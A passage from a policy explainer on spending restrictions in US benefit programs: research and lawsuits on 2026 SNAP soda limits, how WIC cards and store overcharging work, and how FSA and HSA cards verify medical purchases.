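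Before the limits, the two groups bought similar amounts of soda. Average purchases fell from 185 ounces a month in 2025 to 158 in 2026 in the ten states with limits, and from 180 to 169 elsewhere. These averages understate the effect because they count the early months of 2026 as restricted even in states that didn't start until February or April. The main estimate, which compares each household with itself over time and allows for the different starting dates, is a drop of 24 ounces a month. That is two cans, or 13% of what households bought before. The margin of error runs from about 12 to 36 ounces.

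The drop began in the month each state's limits started and continued for the next two months. Bottled water purchases didn't rise, and total spending on food and drink stayed about the same. Energy drink purchases may have fallen slightly, but they were already trending differently in the ten states, so that result is weaker.

More surprisingly, soda purchases fell among the households that could most easily have paid another way. The researchers ranked households by how far their spending on unrestricted food exceeded the typical benefit for a family of their size. In the top quarter, soda purchases fell by 40 ounces a month, or 18.5%. In the bottom quarter, where theory predicts the largest drop, the estimated drop was 12.5 ounces and not statistically significant.

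Allcott and colleagues found nearly the same average fall in a different panel. Among about 15,000 SNAP households followed from January 2025 to June 2026, purchases of excluded drinks fell by 12.4%, with a much narrower range of uncertainty (roughly 10% to 14%). The researchers published their research plan before seeing any data from after the limits began, so they had less room to choose a method that gave a striking result. Because two independent datasets gave similar results, the fall is unlikely to be a fluke of one panel.

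The volumes match less closely. Two cans a month is about 24 a year for a whole household, while Allcott and colleagues estimate about 34 a year per person. Their estimate covers all excluded drinks, not only soda, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the percentage is safer to quote.

### Mental accounting

Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas explain the fall by mental accounting, the habit of sorting money into separate pots by its source or purpose and not moving it freely between them. SNAP makes this easy because the money arrives on its own card. A household that thinks of the EBT card as its grocery budget may not think to spend $20 from its wallet on the soda it used to buy with the card. They add that taking soda off the list may also change recipients' idea of what the grocery money is for, which they call a labelling effect. Earlier research on a large grocery chain had already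 found some evidence for separate pots, as people spent more of an extra SNAP dollar on food than they would of an extra dollar in cash.

The researchers attribute the drop in purchases to the limits mainly by ruling out other causes. The drop was larger when they counted only households still on SNAP in 2026, so it doesn't seem to come from the fall in national enrolment, from 42.0 million people in July 2025 to 37.0 million in April 2026. Higher prices don't explain it either, because households in the ten states paid slightly less per ounce of soda. Health warnings are also an unlikely cause, since most states had won approval at least six months before their limits began, and purchases didn't fall during that time. Shopping across a state line or buying from stores that ignored the rule would have made the measured effect smaller.

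Allcott and colleagues also favour mental accounting, although their detailed results are hard to reconcile with those of Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas. Allcott's team found much stronger effects among households that paid for a larger share of their groceries with EBT. Those should mostly be households with little other grocery money, the group where Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas found the weakest effect. Measurement may explain part of the difference. The NielsenIQ panel doesn't show how much SNAP money a household received, so Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas had to use the average benefit for a household of that size, and their top quarter may contain many households that buy a lot of everything, including soda.

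Embarrassment could produce the same pattern. A shopper whose cola was refused in front of a queue may not buy it next time, even with cash. Neither study fully separates embarrassment from mental accounting.

What people bought instead depended on which products their state excluded. Where a state excluded only some sugary drinks, SNAP households replaced as much as 39% of the lost calories by buying more of the sugary drinks and fruit juices that remained eligible. Allcott and colleagues found no large shift to restaurant soda or to sugary food.

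All these results cover at most the first six months. Nobody yet knows whether households will get used to paying for soda separately and go back to buying as much as before.

### Stigma, confusion and the case for the limits

Allcott and colleagues also surveyed about 9,000 members of their panel on how they felt about the change, in December 2025 and again in July 2026, and compared the change in answers between states with and without limits. Recipients under limits became more likely to feel judged when they paid with SNAP, and more likely to call their state's policy disrespectful or a threat to personal freedom. All three effects were modest, between 0.10 and 0.17 of a standard deviation.

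Marc Craig, an Iowa plaintiff quoted in TheBlaze's *SNAP recipients SUE Trump administration to allow purchases of soda and candy* (2026), said he read the ingredients of everything he bought and still had items refused at the register. At a hearing in Colorado in March 2026, recipients and advocates said people would face stigma if they tried to buy a prohibited item by mistake. They also found it confusing that a drink with 50% juice would be allowed and one with slightly less would not. The state's human services board then voted against the plan, although USDA had approved it.

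Other objections are that the limits, which are meant to improve health, can harm it. Some people with diabetes use candy or soda to treat a sudden drop in blood sugar, and Katharine Deabler-Meadows, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told KUAF that she had heard this from many recipients (*Lawsuit targets SNAP food restrictions in Arkansas, 17 other states*, 2026). An Idaho woman with several chronic illnesses relied on electrolyte drinks and granola bars that the state now restricts, according to the complaint described in KCUR's *Lawsuit seeks to block Missouri and Kansas restrictions on SNAP purchases* (2026). The plaintiffs attribute her dehydration and worsening kidney function to the limits, but no court has tested that claim. Texas exempts medical-grade electrolyte drinks, so a state can allow for some of these cases in its definition if it anticipates them.

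Recipients who have other money can still buy the restricted items, but that is little help to some people. Charlotte Roman, a pensioner in Tallahassee, depends on SNAP for all her food and says she can no longer use it to buy dark chocolate, according to WUSF's *Lawsuit challenges Florida's SNAP restrictions on candy, soda and energy drinks* (2026).

Supporters of the limits argue that public money shouldn't pay for products that may harm people's health. Sugary drinks account for about 9% of SNAP spending and may contribute to obesity and type 2 diabetes, which the government largely pays to treat among SNAP recipients. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said, "We shouldn't be subsidizing people to eat poison." Supporters can also point to the survey by Allcott and colleagues, in which about 60% of recipients said they drank soft drinks more often than they should. But support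 for the limits was much higher among people who weren't on SNAP.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that excluding all sugary drinks from SNAP nationwide would be worth about $1.1 billion a year, with about 70% of that from lower health care costs. In their model, the average adult recipient loses about a quarter of a pound, and the risk of developing type 2 diabetes over ten years falls by 2.5%. They call these predictions more speculative than their purchase data because they rely on other studies' estimates of how sugary drinks affect health. They also don't subtract the harm from stigma or what stores spend on compliance from the $1.1 billion. If the retailers' compliance figure of $759 million a year is accurate and national, it would equal about two-thirds of the benefit, though it also covers limits on candy and other foods.

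### *Aragon v. Rollins*

On 22 June 2026 Amy Berman Jackson, a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., struck down USDA's approvals for Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee and West Virginia, the home states of the five recipients who had sued. Congress had defined the food that SNAP can buy, and the states' requests used different definitions. USDA may waive some SNAP requirements, but the law does not list improving nutrition by narrowing what the benefits buy as a reason for doing so, according to the Los Angeles Times. The judge also found that, for several of the projects, USDA had not given the public notice that federal rules require. She stressed that she was not ruling on whether the limits were a good idea.

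The decision covered only those five states, although USDA had approved the limits in the other 18 under the same authority. Arkansas started its limits nine days later, and its officials said the ruling didn't apply to them. USDA appealed on 21 August to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, according to National Law Review's *USDA Appeals SNAP Waiver Decision but Directs Delayed Implementation* (2026). The appeal was still pending in late November.

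Meanwhile USDA has changed its procedure, making South Carolina and North Dakota wait until 1 November while it published notices and took public comments. It received 47 comments on South Carolina's plan, most of them opposed, and approved the plan without changes, according to MundoNow's *SNAP* (2026). Nebraska, which had lost its first approval in court, got a second one in November. Publishing notices may resolve the judge's procedural objection, but not her main one, that USDA can't replace Congress's definition of food.

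On 18 November the lawyers who had won the June case filed a class action on behalf of recipients in the 18 states that case didn't cover. They want the court to strike down USDA's approvals for those states as well and to stop the agency from granting more under the same provision.

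## WIC: paying only for listed foods

Each state lists the products that WIC covers, so shops don't have to decide whether a granola bar counts as candy. Unlike SNAP, WIC gives a family set quantities of particular foods, plus a small sum for fruit and vegetables.

In Texas in the late 2000s, the standard monthly package for a pregnant woman was 5.5 gallons of milk, six juices, two dozen eggs, two pounds of cheese, 36 ounces of cereal, and either a pound of dried beans or a jar of peanut butter, according to *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Meckel, 2020), a study of the state's move from paper vouchers to cards. Each child aged one to four got a similar package with less milk and juice. The allowance for fruit and vegetables is now $52 a month for a breastfeeding mother. In June 2026 the House voted to cut it to $13, according to *WIC Participation Declines Leave Vulnerable Families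 More Exposed* (National Center for Children in Poverty, 2026).

Fixed quantities protect a family from high prices. If eggs double in price, a SNAP household can afford fewer of them, but a WIC household still gets its two dozen. They also influence what people eat, because families can't trade unwanted beans for extra cheese.

### Who keeps the list up to date

USDA and the states jointly write the rules on which products qualify, including details such as package size and flavour, to ensure good nutrition and hold down costs. Each state then has to match those rules to barcodes, which change constantly as manufacturers alter their products. The 2010 law that required every state to adopt cards also required USDA to build a national database of product codes.

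Some WIC rules specify the brand. For milk, juice, cheese and cereal, Texas required each store to offer its least expensive brand. Stores declared those brands at the start of the fiscal year, so WIC could pay for a brand of milk in one store but not in another. Infant formula manufacturers compete for WIC's business by offering rebates, and WIC covers the winner's brand.

This detail made the card system hard to build. States introduced WIC cards over about two decades, and one early state went back to paper while it revised its system. In the doctoral thesis *Essays on Participant and Vendor Responses to Incentives*, Ambrozek (2022) attributes the long rollout partly to the changing codes and the need to track the cheapest brands.

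Public money paid for much of the switch. USDA spent $30.5 million on it in fiscal year 2013, according to Ambrozek, Beatty and Zhan's *Safety Net Payment Digitization and Participant Outcomes*. More than 80% of WIC stores in Texas already had suitable tills, and the state reimbursed the others for new ones and for three years of maintenance. A store that joins after its state has switched usually has to buy its own equipment. Retailers covered by the 2026 SNAP limits have also had to pay for their own updates.

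Far fewer stores accept WIC than SNAP, about 40,000 in 2023 according to *Vendors' Perceptions and Experiences with WIC Online Shopping Implementation*. Each state approves its own stores, so a national chain has to apply state by state. Stores must also keep the listed foods in stock. Texas required at least 13.5 gallons of milk in several types, six dozen eggs and three one-pound bags of dried beans, which ruled out many convenience stores because they had too little refrigerated space.

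### What happens at the till

A pregnant woman with the Texas package might bring a gallon of milk, a dozen eggs and a box of cereal to the checkout. Only the milk and eggs are on the list.

The cashier scans all three, and the till looks up the store's ordinary prices, say $4, $3 and $5. When the woman presents her card, the system compares each barcode with the state's master list. It accepts the milk and eggs but not the cereal, and subtracts the accepted items from the quantities on her card, leaving 4.5 gallons and one dozen. She can put the cereal back or pay for it herself. The till then stores a record of the sale for the state and prints a list of the foods she has left that month.

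The woman pays nothing for the milk and eggs, and the state repays the store $7. The state limits how much it will repay for each food. Meckel reports that Texas repaid no more than 120% of the average price at similar stores, so if those stores charged $4 on average for that milk, the state would repay at most $4.80. The limits have to allow for real differences in price between stores, and Meckel thinks they seldom had much effect.

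The check covers only the barcode, so a cashier can still get around it by scanning an approved cereal and handing over a different one. Texas treats this as a violation, refuses to pay the difference in price, and disqualifies a store for three or more instances.

### Why stores overcharge

The woman in this example has no reason to care what the milk costs. The milk allowance on her card is measured in gallons, so a gallon at $4.80 uses as much of it as a gallon at $4. A SNAP customer would notice the extra 80 cents because it leaves less money for other food.

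Paper vouchers let stores take advantage of this. The cashier wrote the price of each item on the voucher by hand, and the store mailed it to the state for repayment. A store could charge $4 a gallon at the till and write $4.80 on the voucher, which would bring in an extra $400 a month on 500 gallons.

USDA defines overcharging as charging a WIC customer more than another customer would pay for the same item in the same store, so a store that is expensive for everyone isn't overcharging. USDA estimated that 9.3% of all WIC stores and 19.7% of small ones overcharged in fiscal year 2009.

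When a store overcharges, the family still gets the permitted milk, so overcharging isn't diversion. The government bears the loss, whereas in SNAP trafficking the cardholder does.

Texas investigators looked for overcharging by posing as WIC customers, noting the shelf prices and later comparing them with the prices on the voucher. The state investigated only 7.7% of the stores it had flagged as high-risk, and a store caught overcharging had to repay only the difference. Meckel points out that, given these incentives, every store would be expected to overcharge. She suggests that the trouble of an investigation or damage to their reputation may have deterred some.

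Independent shops in poor areas were the most likely to overcharge. Texas found overcharging in 20% of its investigations of those shops, compared with 3.8% of its investigations of chain stores in better-off areas. Nearly all the penalties were for prices, and very few were for supplying unlisted foods. Because there were so few investigations, this is only weak evidence that stores rarely supplied unlisted foods.

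### Texas moves from vouchers to cards

WIC cards make overcharging much harder because the till sets the price before the customer pays. The store can't charge WIC and cash customers different prices without changing the price on the shelf.

Texas introduced the cards in groups of counties between June 2005 and March 2009, so Meckel could compare counties that had switched with those still using paper. She used state records of WIC stores, price data from a Nielsen panel of households that scan their purchases, and nearly two million birth certificates, on which mothers had stated whether they received WIC food while pregnant.

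Overcharging seems to have fallen sharply. Of the investigations that ended before a county switched, 13.0% led to a penalty for overcharging, compared with 3.4% of those that ended afterwards. Investigations could take up to three years, so some of those that ended after the switch probably concerned paper vouchers, and the true fall may have been larger.

But once cards arrived, independent stores became 5.4 percentage points more likely to drop out of WIC, and the number of independent WIC stores in an average county fell by 10.7%. Chain stores as a group showed no significant change, although those in poorer areas were more likely to leave than those elsewhere.

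The cost of the new equipment doesn't seem to explain these exits. Pharmacies, military stores and shops that served mainly WIC customers also had to install the card system, but they didn't leave in greater numbers. Special payment rules had already kept most of them from overcharging. Meckel concludes that the extra income from overcharging had covered some small shops' cost of stocking foods that few of their other customers bought.

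Independent shops that stayed in WIC charged customers who weren't on WIC 6.4% more for WIC foods, while prices for similar foods that WIC didn't cover stayed about the same. The estimate leaves out milk, juice, cheese and cereal, because Meckel couldn't tell which brands each store had declared. The foods it includes account for about 30% of WIC food spending. The data also don't include store names, so she inferred from ZIP codes which stores accepted WIC.

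Participation among pregnant women fell by 5.2%, and somewhat more among the poorest mothers. This drop is harder to explain because so few stores were lost. Independent shops were only about a fifth of WIC stores, so losing a tenth of them removed about 2% of all stores. For store closures to account for the whole drop, that 2% must have served at least 5% of participants. Meckel finds this plausible because these shops were in poor areas with few other grocers.

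Her judgement of the reform depends on that drop. She calculates that the switch made society worse off if the benefit of enrolling one more household exceeds 33 cents per dollar of food, and outside estimates of that benefit are $5.82 or more. At that value, almost all the loss comes from women who no longer took part. Meckel would keep the cards and pay stores in underserved areas to join WIC.

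### Did the same thing happen elsewhere?

*Unanticipated Effects of Electronic Benefits Transfer on WIC Stores and Redemptions* (Ambrozek, Beatty and colleagues, 2025) used USDA's nationwide records of WIC stores and found that the number of independent stores fell by 10% with the switch to electronic benefits. It found no significant change in the value of the food that families claimed, but it had claims data only for ZIP codes with enough stores for USDA to release the figures without exposing any one store's sales. In an earlier version of the study, in Ambrozek's thesis, the claims data covered only about 20% of the national total. A family whose only nearby WIC store closed is likely to live in one of the missing ZIP codes.

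Anderson (2025), in *Intensive Margin Participation Frictions*, compared states that switched in different years and found no significant change in the share of eligible people taking part. The estimates rule out a rise of more than about 2.5 percentage points. Food spending per participant fell by 5% to 16%, depending on the method.

Ambrozek, Beatty and Zhan instead found a small rise in participation. Using birth certificates, as Meckel had, they compared counties in 45 states between 2009 and 2019 and estimated that the share of new mothers on WIC rose by 0.52 percentage points, or 1.3%. The effect grew over the following years. The share of births that were premature fell by 0.48 percentage points, but they found no clear evidence that more families had enough food.

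| Study | Area | Independent stores | Participation | Use of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meckel | Texas counties, 2005–2010 | down 10.7% | down 5.2% among pregnant women | – |
| Ambrozek and colleagues | nationwide | down 10% | – | no significant change where data exist |
| Anderson | states, 2005–2020 | – | no significant change | food spending per person down 5–16% |
| Ambrozek, Beatty and Zhan | counties in 45 states, 2009–2019 | – | up 1.3% among new mothers | – |

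The two multi-state results on participation are compatible. About 55% of new mothers are eligible for WIC, so a rise of 0.52 percentage points among all new mothers is a rise of about 0.9 points among eligible mothers. Anderson's data are too coarse to show a change that small.

The Texas result is harder to reconcile with those from other states. Texas switched early, and Ambrozek and colleagues found that states that switched early lost more stores, perhaps because later states had better technology or learned from the earlier ones' mistakes. The county study leaves Texas out because the state had almost finished switching when the data begin. So the Texas result could be right for Texas but a poor guide to other states.

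Anderson raises two objections to Meckel's study. First, WIC changed its food packages in October 2009, shortly after Texas finished introducing the cards, and new requirements to stock fresh produce hit independent shops hardest. That doesn't explain why Texas shops started leaving when cards reached their own county, at dates from 2007 to early 2009. Second, people can shop across county lines, which blurs the comparison between counties. This is a fair point, but being able to use a shop in the next county should make losing a local one less harmful, so the study may well understate the harm.

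The fall in spending per participant is also open to interpretation. Families had to use a paper voucher all at once and lost anything they left on it, so they had a reason to take food they didn't much want. With a card they can buy the milk this week and leave the beans. Anderson found no increase in food insecurity and thinks families stopped taking food they didn't value.

Lower prices could produce the same fall, since the state pays less for the same gallon when a store stops overcharging. Anderson rejects this as the main cause because independent stores receive less than a quarter of WIC spending, so their WIC revenue would have to drop by about 60% to explain a fall of 15%. If the true fall is 5%, a drop of about 20% would be enough, which is more plausible. There is also some evidence that unused benefits can do harm. *Lower redemption of monthly Special Supplemental Nutrition Program*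 (Anderson, Yepez and Whaley, 2023; a different Anderson) found that Southern California households using less of their benefits were more likely to leave WIC.

Losing a store can affect families whatever the reason. Ambrozek's thesis examined what happened when California disqualified a WIC store for breaking the rules. Participants who had shopped there became 32% less likely to take part in WIC afterwards. Those who stayed in WIC claimed about $5 less food a month, though this may be partly because they moved to cheaper shops. Simpler regressions in the thesis gave smaller effects on participation, one of which was not statistically significant.

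### Reselling infant formula

As with SNAP, people can resell what they buy with a WIC card. Infant formula is the obvious thing to sell because it is expensive, comes in sealed containers and keeps for months. A mother whose baby breastfeeds more than she expected might have three cans left at the end of the month and sell them online.

Clinics can limit this by issuing less. They adjust the amount of formula for partly breastfed babies, and Texas allows staff to reduce a package when a family can't use all of it. Cards may also help a little, since a parent no longer has to take all the formula on a voucher at once or lose the rest.

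It is hard to tell how much formula people resell. Meckel cites a 1999 GAO report as evidence that fraud by WIC participants is rare, and Texas flagged very few stores over participants' behaviour. But Texas looked for warning signs such as complaints, consecutive voucher numbers and customers from outside the area, which would not reveal a parent who bought formula normally and sold it later from home.

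Counting advertisements wouldn't settle the matter either. Anyone can buy the brand that WIC covers, so an advertisement for a sealed can doesn't show whether the seller got it with WIC benefits, with cash or as a gift.

### Refused items and embarrassment

With paper vouchers, correcting a mistake was slow and public. Customers had to separate their WIC food from everything else, and the cashier checked each item's brand and size. Anyone who had picked the wrong cheese had to give it up, pay for it, or go back to the shelf and queue again. Ambrozek, Beatty and Zhan cite interviews in which rural participants said other shoppers identified them as "one of them" and store clerks criticised them for "wasting the government's money".

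Reducing this stigma was one goal of the national plan for cards, according to the National WIC Association (2019). Interviews in Michigan and Nevada suggest that cards helped. A Michigan participant liked being able to use the self-checkout without worrying about the cashier's reaction, and one in Nevada said that cashiers no longer dreaded seeing a WIC customer. Participation also rose most where Ambrozek, Beatty and Zhan expected stigma to be strongest, such as rural counties and areas where few other shoppers use WIC. That fits the interviews, although the researchers did not measure stigma directly.

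Even with cards, participants still struggle to remember which brands and products qualify, according to *Association Between Usage of an App to Redeem Prescribed Food Benefits*. Paper vouchers doubled as a shopping list, but card users have to check their balance on their last receipt, by phone or in an app. Several states are testing online WIC shopping, which could keep people from choosing the wrong item in the store, and 62% of participants say they would use it.

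Many families leave a large part of the benefit unspent. Households in a California survey used an average of 54% of their WIC food over the previous year, according to *Associations of Geographic Access to Special Supplemental Nutrition Program*, though the 2022 formula shortage probably lowered that figure. In April 2026, WIC cut the quantities of some foods that families most often left unclaimed.

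Mississippi's experience gives a rough measure of how much shopping deters people from using WIC. Participants used to collect their food from state-run warehouses, until the state closed these and sent them to ordinary shops. The cost per participant fell by 32%, but participation fell by 12–14%, with the largest declines among children and disadvantaged groups. Meckel (2025) attributes the drop in participation to the burden of shopping and finds little sign that paperwork or travel was responsible.

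## Health spending cards: checked at the till or left to the tax return

A WIC list covers a few kinds of food, while American health accounts cover medical purchases from surgery to aspirin. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces the limit differently for two types of account. Someone with a flexible spending account (FSA) must prove that each purchase was medical. Someone with a health savings account (HSA) can spend the money on anything, but owes tax and usually a penalty on whatever wasn't medical.

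The difference comes partly from who owns the money. An employer owns an FSA and keeps what the employee doesn't spend, while an HSA belongs to its holder, who must have a high-deductible insurance plan to pay into it (Rubin, 2008). If an employer paid out FSA money without checking what it was for, the account would just be a way to pay untaxed wages.

### From merchant codes to barcodes

An FSA holder without a card pays the dentist, sends in a receipt and waits to be reimbursed, while a card takes the money from the account before anyone has seen a receipt. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2003-43* (2003), a published opinion on how tax law applies to particular facts, set out how an employer could allow such card payments.

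The employer had to limit the card to merchant category codes for health care, such as doctors, pharmacies and hospitals. Employees had to promise each year to use it only for medical expenses. The employer also needed substantiation (proof that the expense was medical) for every payment, and the IRS accepted three kinds of automatic proof:

- The payment equals the employee's copayment, the fixed fee that an insured patient pays. If a doctor's visit has a $15 copayment, a $15 payment at a doctor's office needs no receipt.
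- The payment repeats an approved one, such as a monthly prescription refill at the same pharmacy for the same amount.
- The seller or another independent party confirms the expense at the time of sale.

Any other payment was conditional until the employee sent a receipt showing the item, the date and the amount.

The IRS refused to let employers check only a sample of payments. In its example, an employer reviewed 20% of dental payments above $100 and 5% of doctors' bills below $150, and ignored anything under $25. The IRS ruled that every payment under such a plan was taxable income, including those for real medical care. In SNAP, by contrast, USDA examines the payments of only a minority of stores.

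With merchant codes alone, the card wouldn't pay for aspirin at a supermarket but would pay for shampoo and snacks at a pharmacy. In July 2006 the IRS approved an item-level check, the inventory information approval system (IIAS), in Notice 2006-69 (*Internal Revenue Bulletin*, 2006). Any store that installed the system could take the cards.

Few people in the card industry welcomed this at first, because the notice suggested that supermarkets without such a system might have to stop taking the cards. After what ThinkAdvisor (2006) called an outcry, the IRS's *Notice 2007-2* (2007) gave supermarkets, discount stores, wholesale clubs and online sellers of prescription drugs until the end of 2007 to install one. Employers had to collect receipts in the meantime.

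The same notice ended the special treatment of pharmacies, partly to create a "level playing field" with supermarkets. A pharmacy would have to install the item check too, unless it met the 90% rule on medical sales. The IRS first set the deadline at the end of 2008, then moved it to 30 June 2009. Neither notice included an estimate of how much FSA money had been spent on shampoo and snacks.

### A $70.75 basket

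In an IRS example, an employee with $100 in an FSA brings $20.75 of aspirin, antacid and cold medicine to the till, along with $50 of other goods. The card pays the $20.75, and the employee pays the other $50 some other way. That leaves $79.25 in the FSA, and the employee doesn't need to send anyone a receipt, because the check at the till counts as proof.

At a pharmacy that relies on the 90% rule, the card could pay for the whole basket. The bank recognises the store by its identity number, but the payment request doesn't separate medicine from other goods. The plan administrator (the firm that runs the FSA for the employer) would then ask for a receipt and find $50 of non-medical goods.

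The employer has to get that $50 back. It asks the employee to repay, and if that fails it takes the money from wages where the law allows. After that it can subtract the $50 from later claims, so an employee who sends in a genuine $60 dental bill would receive $10. If none of this works, the employer treats the $50 like any other business debt. This process is usually called "pay and chase". An employee who loses the receipt is worse off, because they can't prove they bought the $20.75 of medicine either.

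Copayment matching can remove the need for a receipt, but it can also flag medical purchases and pass non-medical ones. In 2006 the IRS extended it to payments of up to five times a plan's highest copayment. Suppose a plan charges $5 for generic prescriptions and $10 for others. Three of each come to $45, which passes. Two $10 prescriptions and a $7 bottle of cough medicine come to $27, which doesn't match any combination of copayments, so the employee has to send a receipt even though everything was medical. But $10 of shampoo from a 90% pharmacy would presumably pass, because the match uses only the amount and the type of seller.

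### Who keeps the list

SIGIS, a non-profit standards organisation rather than a government body, maintains the list of eligible products and updates it monthly. Stores that use the SIGIS system must follow its list for national brands, but they classify their own-brand and local products themselves under SIGIS criteria. The IRS doesn't require stores to use this list, so a store could build its own system and negotiate with plan administrators one by one.

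Stores pay for the checking, which may require a membership, new software or a new till. The National Association of Chain Drug Stores told American Banker's *Health Care Debit Rx* that its members had needed "a fair amount of software coding", but couldn't put a figure on it. A pharmacy that qualifies under the 90% rule avoids the technical work by registering and attesting to its sales. Each branch must qualify separately, and a supermarket can't register just its pharmacy counter.

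An item check also works only if the seller prices items separately. SIGIS won't accept an online clinic that combines the cost of a prescription with a consultation or subscription fee.

### Declined cards and demands for receipts

One FSA holder asked the IRS why a card didn't work at a medical facility. The facility had the wrong merchant code, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Information Letter Addresses Substantiation Requirements for Debit Card Programs*, which describes the IRS's November 2018 reply. The IRS doesn't assign merchant codes, as Porte Brown's *IRS Information Letter Addresses Substantiation Requirements for Debit Card Programs* notes, so it couldn't correct this one.

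Another inquiry concerned someone whose administrator had switched off their card because documents were missing. The IRS answered that the administrator had to do so, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Information Letters Address Substantiation Rules for Health FSA Debit Card Programs*. If a card payment doesn't identify the item or service, the administrator must ask for more information and deactivate the card if the proof doesn't arrive in time. The IRS suggested that the person ask about filing claims directly, though they would still need to find the documents.

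A card can still fail at an approved till. Some employers' plans, for example, pay only for prescriptions and would not cover the aspirin. These complaints show that the rules can cause trouble for people who have done nothing wrong, but as individual cases they don't show how many payments fail.

### The HSA: spend first, report later

FSA rules forbid employers from taking the employee's word that an expense was medical. HSAs normally rely on the holder's word, and the bank doesn't have to ask for proof, although some administrators choose to block non-medical merchant codes.

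After the year ends, the bank reports the total withdrawn on Form 1099-SA. The holder enters that total on Form 8889, part of the tax return, and declares how much of it went on medical expenses. The tax program TurboTax asks whether the holder spent all the money on medical expenses, according to *Form 8889* (2026), a thread on its user forum. Holders keep their receipts and need to show them only if audited.

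Any non-medical spending is subject to income tax plus an additional 20% tax, according to the IRS guidance quoted in First Dollar's *IRS penalties for unsubstantiated or non-qualified expenses*. In an example from TaxLineHero, a tax help site, someone in the 22% tax bracket who withdraws $5,000 owes $1,100 in income tax and a $1,000 penalty, and keeps $2,900. The penalty no longer applies once the holder turns 65 or becomes disabled.

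This amounts to a legal way to turn restricted money into cash. The holder in the example keeps $58 of every $100, slightly more than the $50 that a SNAP recipient typically gets from a dishonest shopkeeper. Of the $42 lost, $22 is tax that the holder would have paid on ordinary wages, so the extra loss is $20. Because the rule allows non-medical spending, diversion in an HSA means buying something non-medical and reporting it as medical.

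The IRS can easily check how much someone withdrew from a health savings account, but not what they spent it on. On the same forum, BIG-BLUE1, in *I have a HSA the IRS says that premature distribution are subject*, describes being told that the 20% tax applied after a return showed withdrawals of $284 instead of $2,836, although the holder said all the money had gone on medical expenses. The mistake was noticed because the totals didn't match. Someone who reported the full $2,836 and falsely called it medical would probably go undetected unless the IRS audited the return.

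### How much non-medical spending goes unreported

There is no good estimate of how much money from health savings accounts (HSAs) goes to non-medical purchases. The most useful figures date from 2008, when about 7 million people had HSAs. That year, House Democrats proposed making banks obtain proof that spending was medical, and pointed to HSA money spent at casinos and escort services.

Much of the argument rested on data from Evolution Benefits, a company that ran health cards. Its chief executive, Robert Patricelli, said that 23% of HSA transactions and 12% of HSA money went to non-medical sellers. Some of that spending could still have been medical, because those sellers included petrol stations and groceries with pharmacies, and petrol for a trip to the doctor is a medical expense. The two percentages imply that the average payment to a non-medical seller was a little under half the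 average payment to a medical one. That would fit small purchases of groceries and petrol, but it doesn't show what people bought.

Evolution's customers may not have been typical either. NCPA's *More Mischief from the Dark Side*, a blog post attacking the proposal, claimed that Evolution's card worked at any kind of seller, while the leading HSA administrators restricted theirs by merchant code.

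A Treasury official testified that 8.4% of HSA owners had reported at least some withdrawals as taxable. This can't be compared directly with the 23%, which is a share of transactions rather than people. Congress's tax estimators expected the proposal to raise $308 million over ten years, or about $31 million a year. That figure includes the effect of people putting less money into HSAs, so it isn't an estimate of unpaid tax.

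Opponents said that members had only anecdotal evidence and that banks would need costly new systems, according to BenefitsPRO's *Taxpayer Assistance and Simplification Act* (2008). Evolution also opposed the bill. It wanted administrators to report unproven amounts to the holder and the IRS, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Tax Bill With HSA Expense Provision* (2008), so that the IRS could have checked those amounts without requiring a receipt for every expense. The House passed the requirement by 238 votes to 179, as Workforce's *House Passes HSA Reporting Bill* (2008) reported, but the White House threatened a veto and the requirement never became law.

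A similar tax on retirement accounts gives some idea of how well people report penalties on themselves. Americans who withdraw retirement savings early generally owe an extra 10%. *Millions of Taxpayers Took Early Retirement Distributions* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA), found that some neither paid the tax nor claimed an exception. Nearly 3 million people who received $12.9 billion in 2021 failed to pay, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Millions of Americans Dodging Taxes on Early Retirement Withdrawals* (2024), and about 2.3 million of them hadn't reported the withdrawals as income. Some may have qualified for an exception they didn't claim. The result can't be applied directly to HSAs, where most spending is probably medical and owes no tax. But misreporting should be harder to detect in an HSA, because the tax depends on what the holder bought.

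### Letters of medical necessity

Some purchases are medical for one buyer and not for another, so a product list cannot determine whether they qualify. A gym membership is normally a personal expense, but it may qualify if a doctor recommends exercise to treat a particular condition. A letter of medical necessity is a clinician's statement that a patient needs a product or service to treat a specific condition.

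Truemed, an American company, has made these letters part of online shopping. A customer answers some questions, and a clinician in its network decides whether to issue a letter. Getting one from the customer's own doctor might have taken weeks. In NutraIngredients' *Truemed unlocks HSA/FSA coverage for dietary supplements* (2024), Truemed's founder, Justin Mares, compared the company to PayPal "with a doctor's network built into it" and said the network had 60 physicians.

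In March 2024 the IRS warned about companies that misrepresent general wellness spending as medical care (IRS, 2024). In its example, a man pays a company for a "doctor's note" to cover healthier food, and his FSA administrator rejects the claim because food isn't a medical expense, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tries to Clear Up Confusion on Medical Expenses* (2024). The IRS also warned that a plan that pays for non-medical expenses could lose its tax status, making even genuine medical payments taxable. Wagner Law Group's *IRS Warns Companies are Making False Statements About Health Plan Reimbursements* calls this part ominous. The risk gives administrators a strong reason to refuse doubtful letters.

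The main dispute is over how much contact a clinician needs with the buyer. *IRS Alert*, from the benefits firm DBS, argues that a letter should generally follow a face-to-face or telehealth visit and that an online questionnaire, of the kind it says Truemed uses, isn't adequate. Truemed replies that licensed practitioners review each case. Its co-founder, Calley Means, objected to the alert partly because food has counted as a medical expense for people with certain conditions, according to Best Life's *IRS Issues New Warning on Claiming Expenses*. That is compatible with the IRS's position, which depends on whether a particular person has such a condition.

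The warning doesn't seem to have stopped the business. In a press release, Truemed (2026) claimed to have more than 3,000 merchants and to have raised $34 million in a December 2025 funding round. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with Clarity Benefit Solutions, which administers FSAs and HSAs.

The supplement industry wants its products to be eligible without a letter. Five trade associations asked the IRS for this in August 2025, according to NutraIngredients' *Trade associations call on IRS to change tax code* (2025). Nine Republican members of Congress made a similar request in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senators Urge IRS to Let Tax-Free Dollars Purchase Vitamins* (2026). A bill to cover up to $1,000 a year of gym fees and other exercise costs without a letter has failed to pass in several sessions of Congress.

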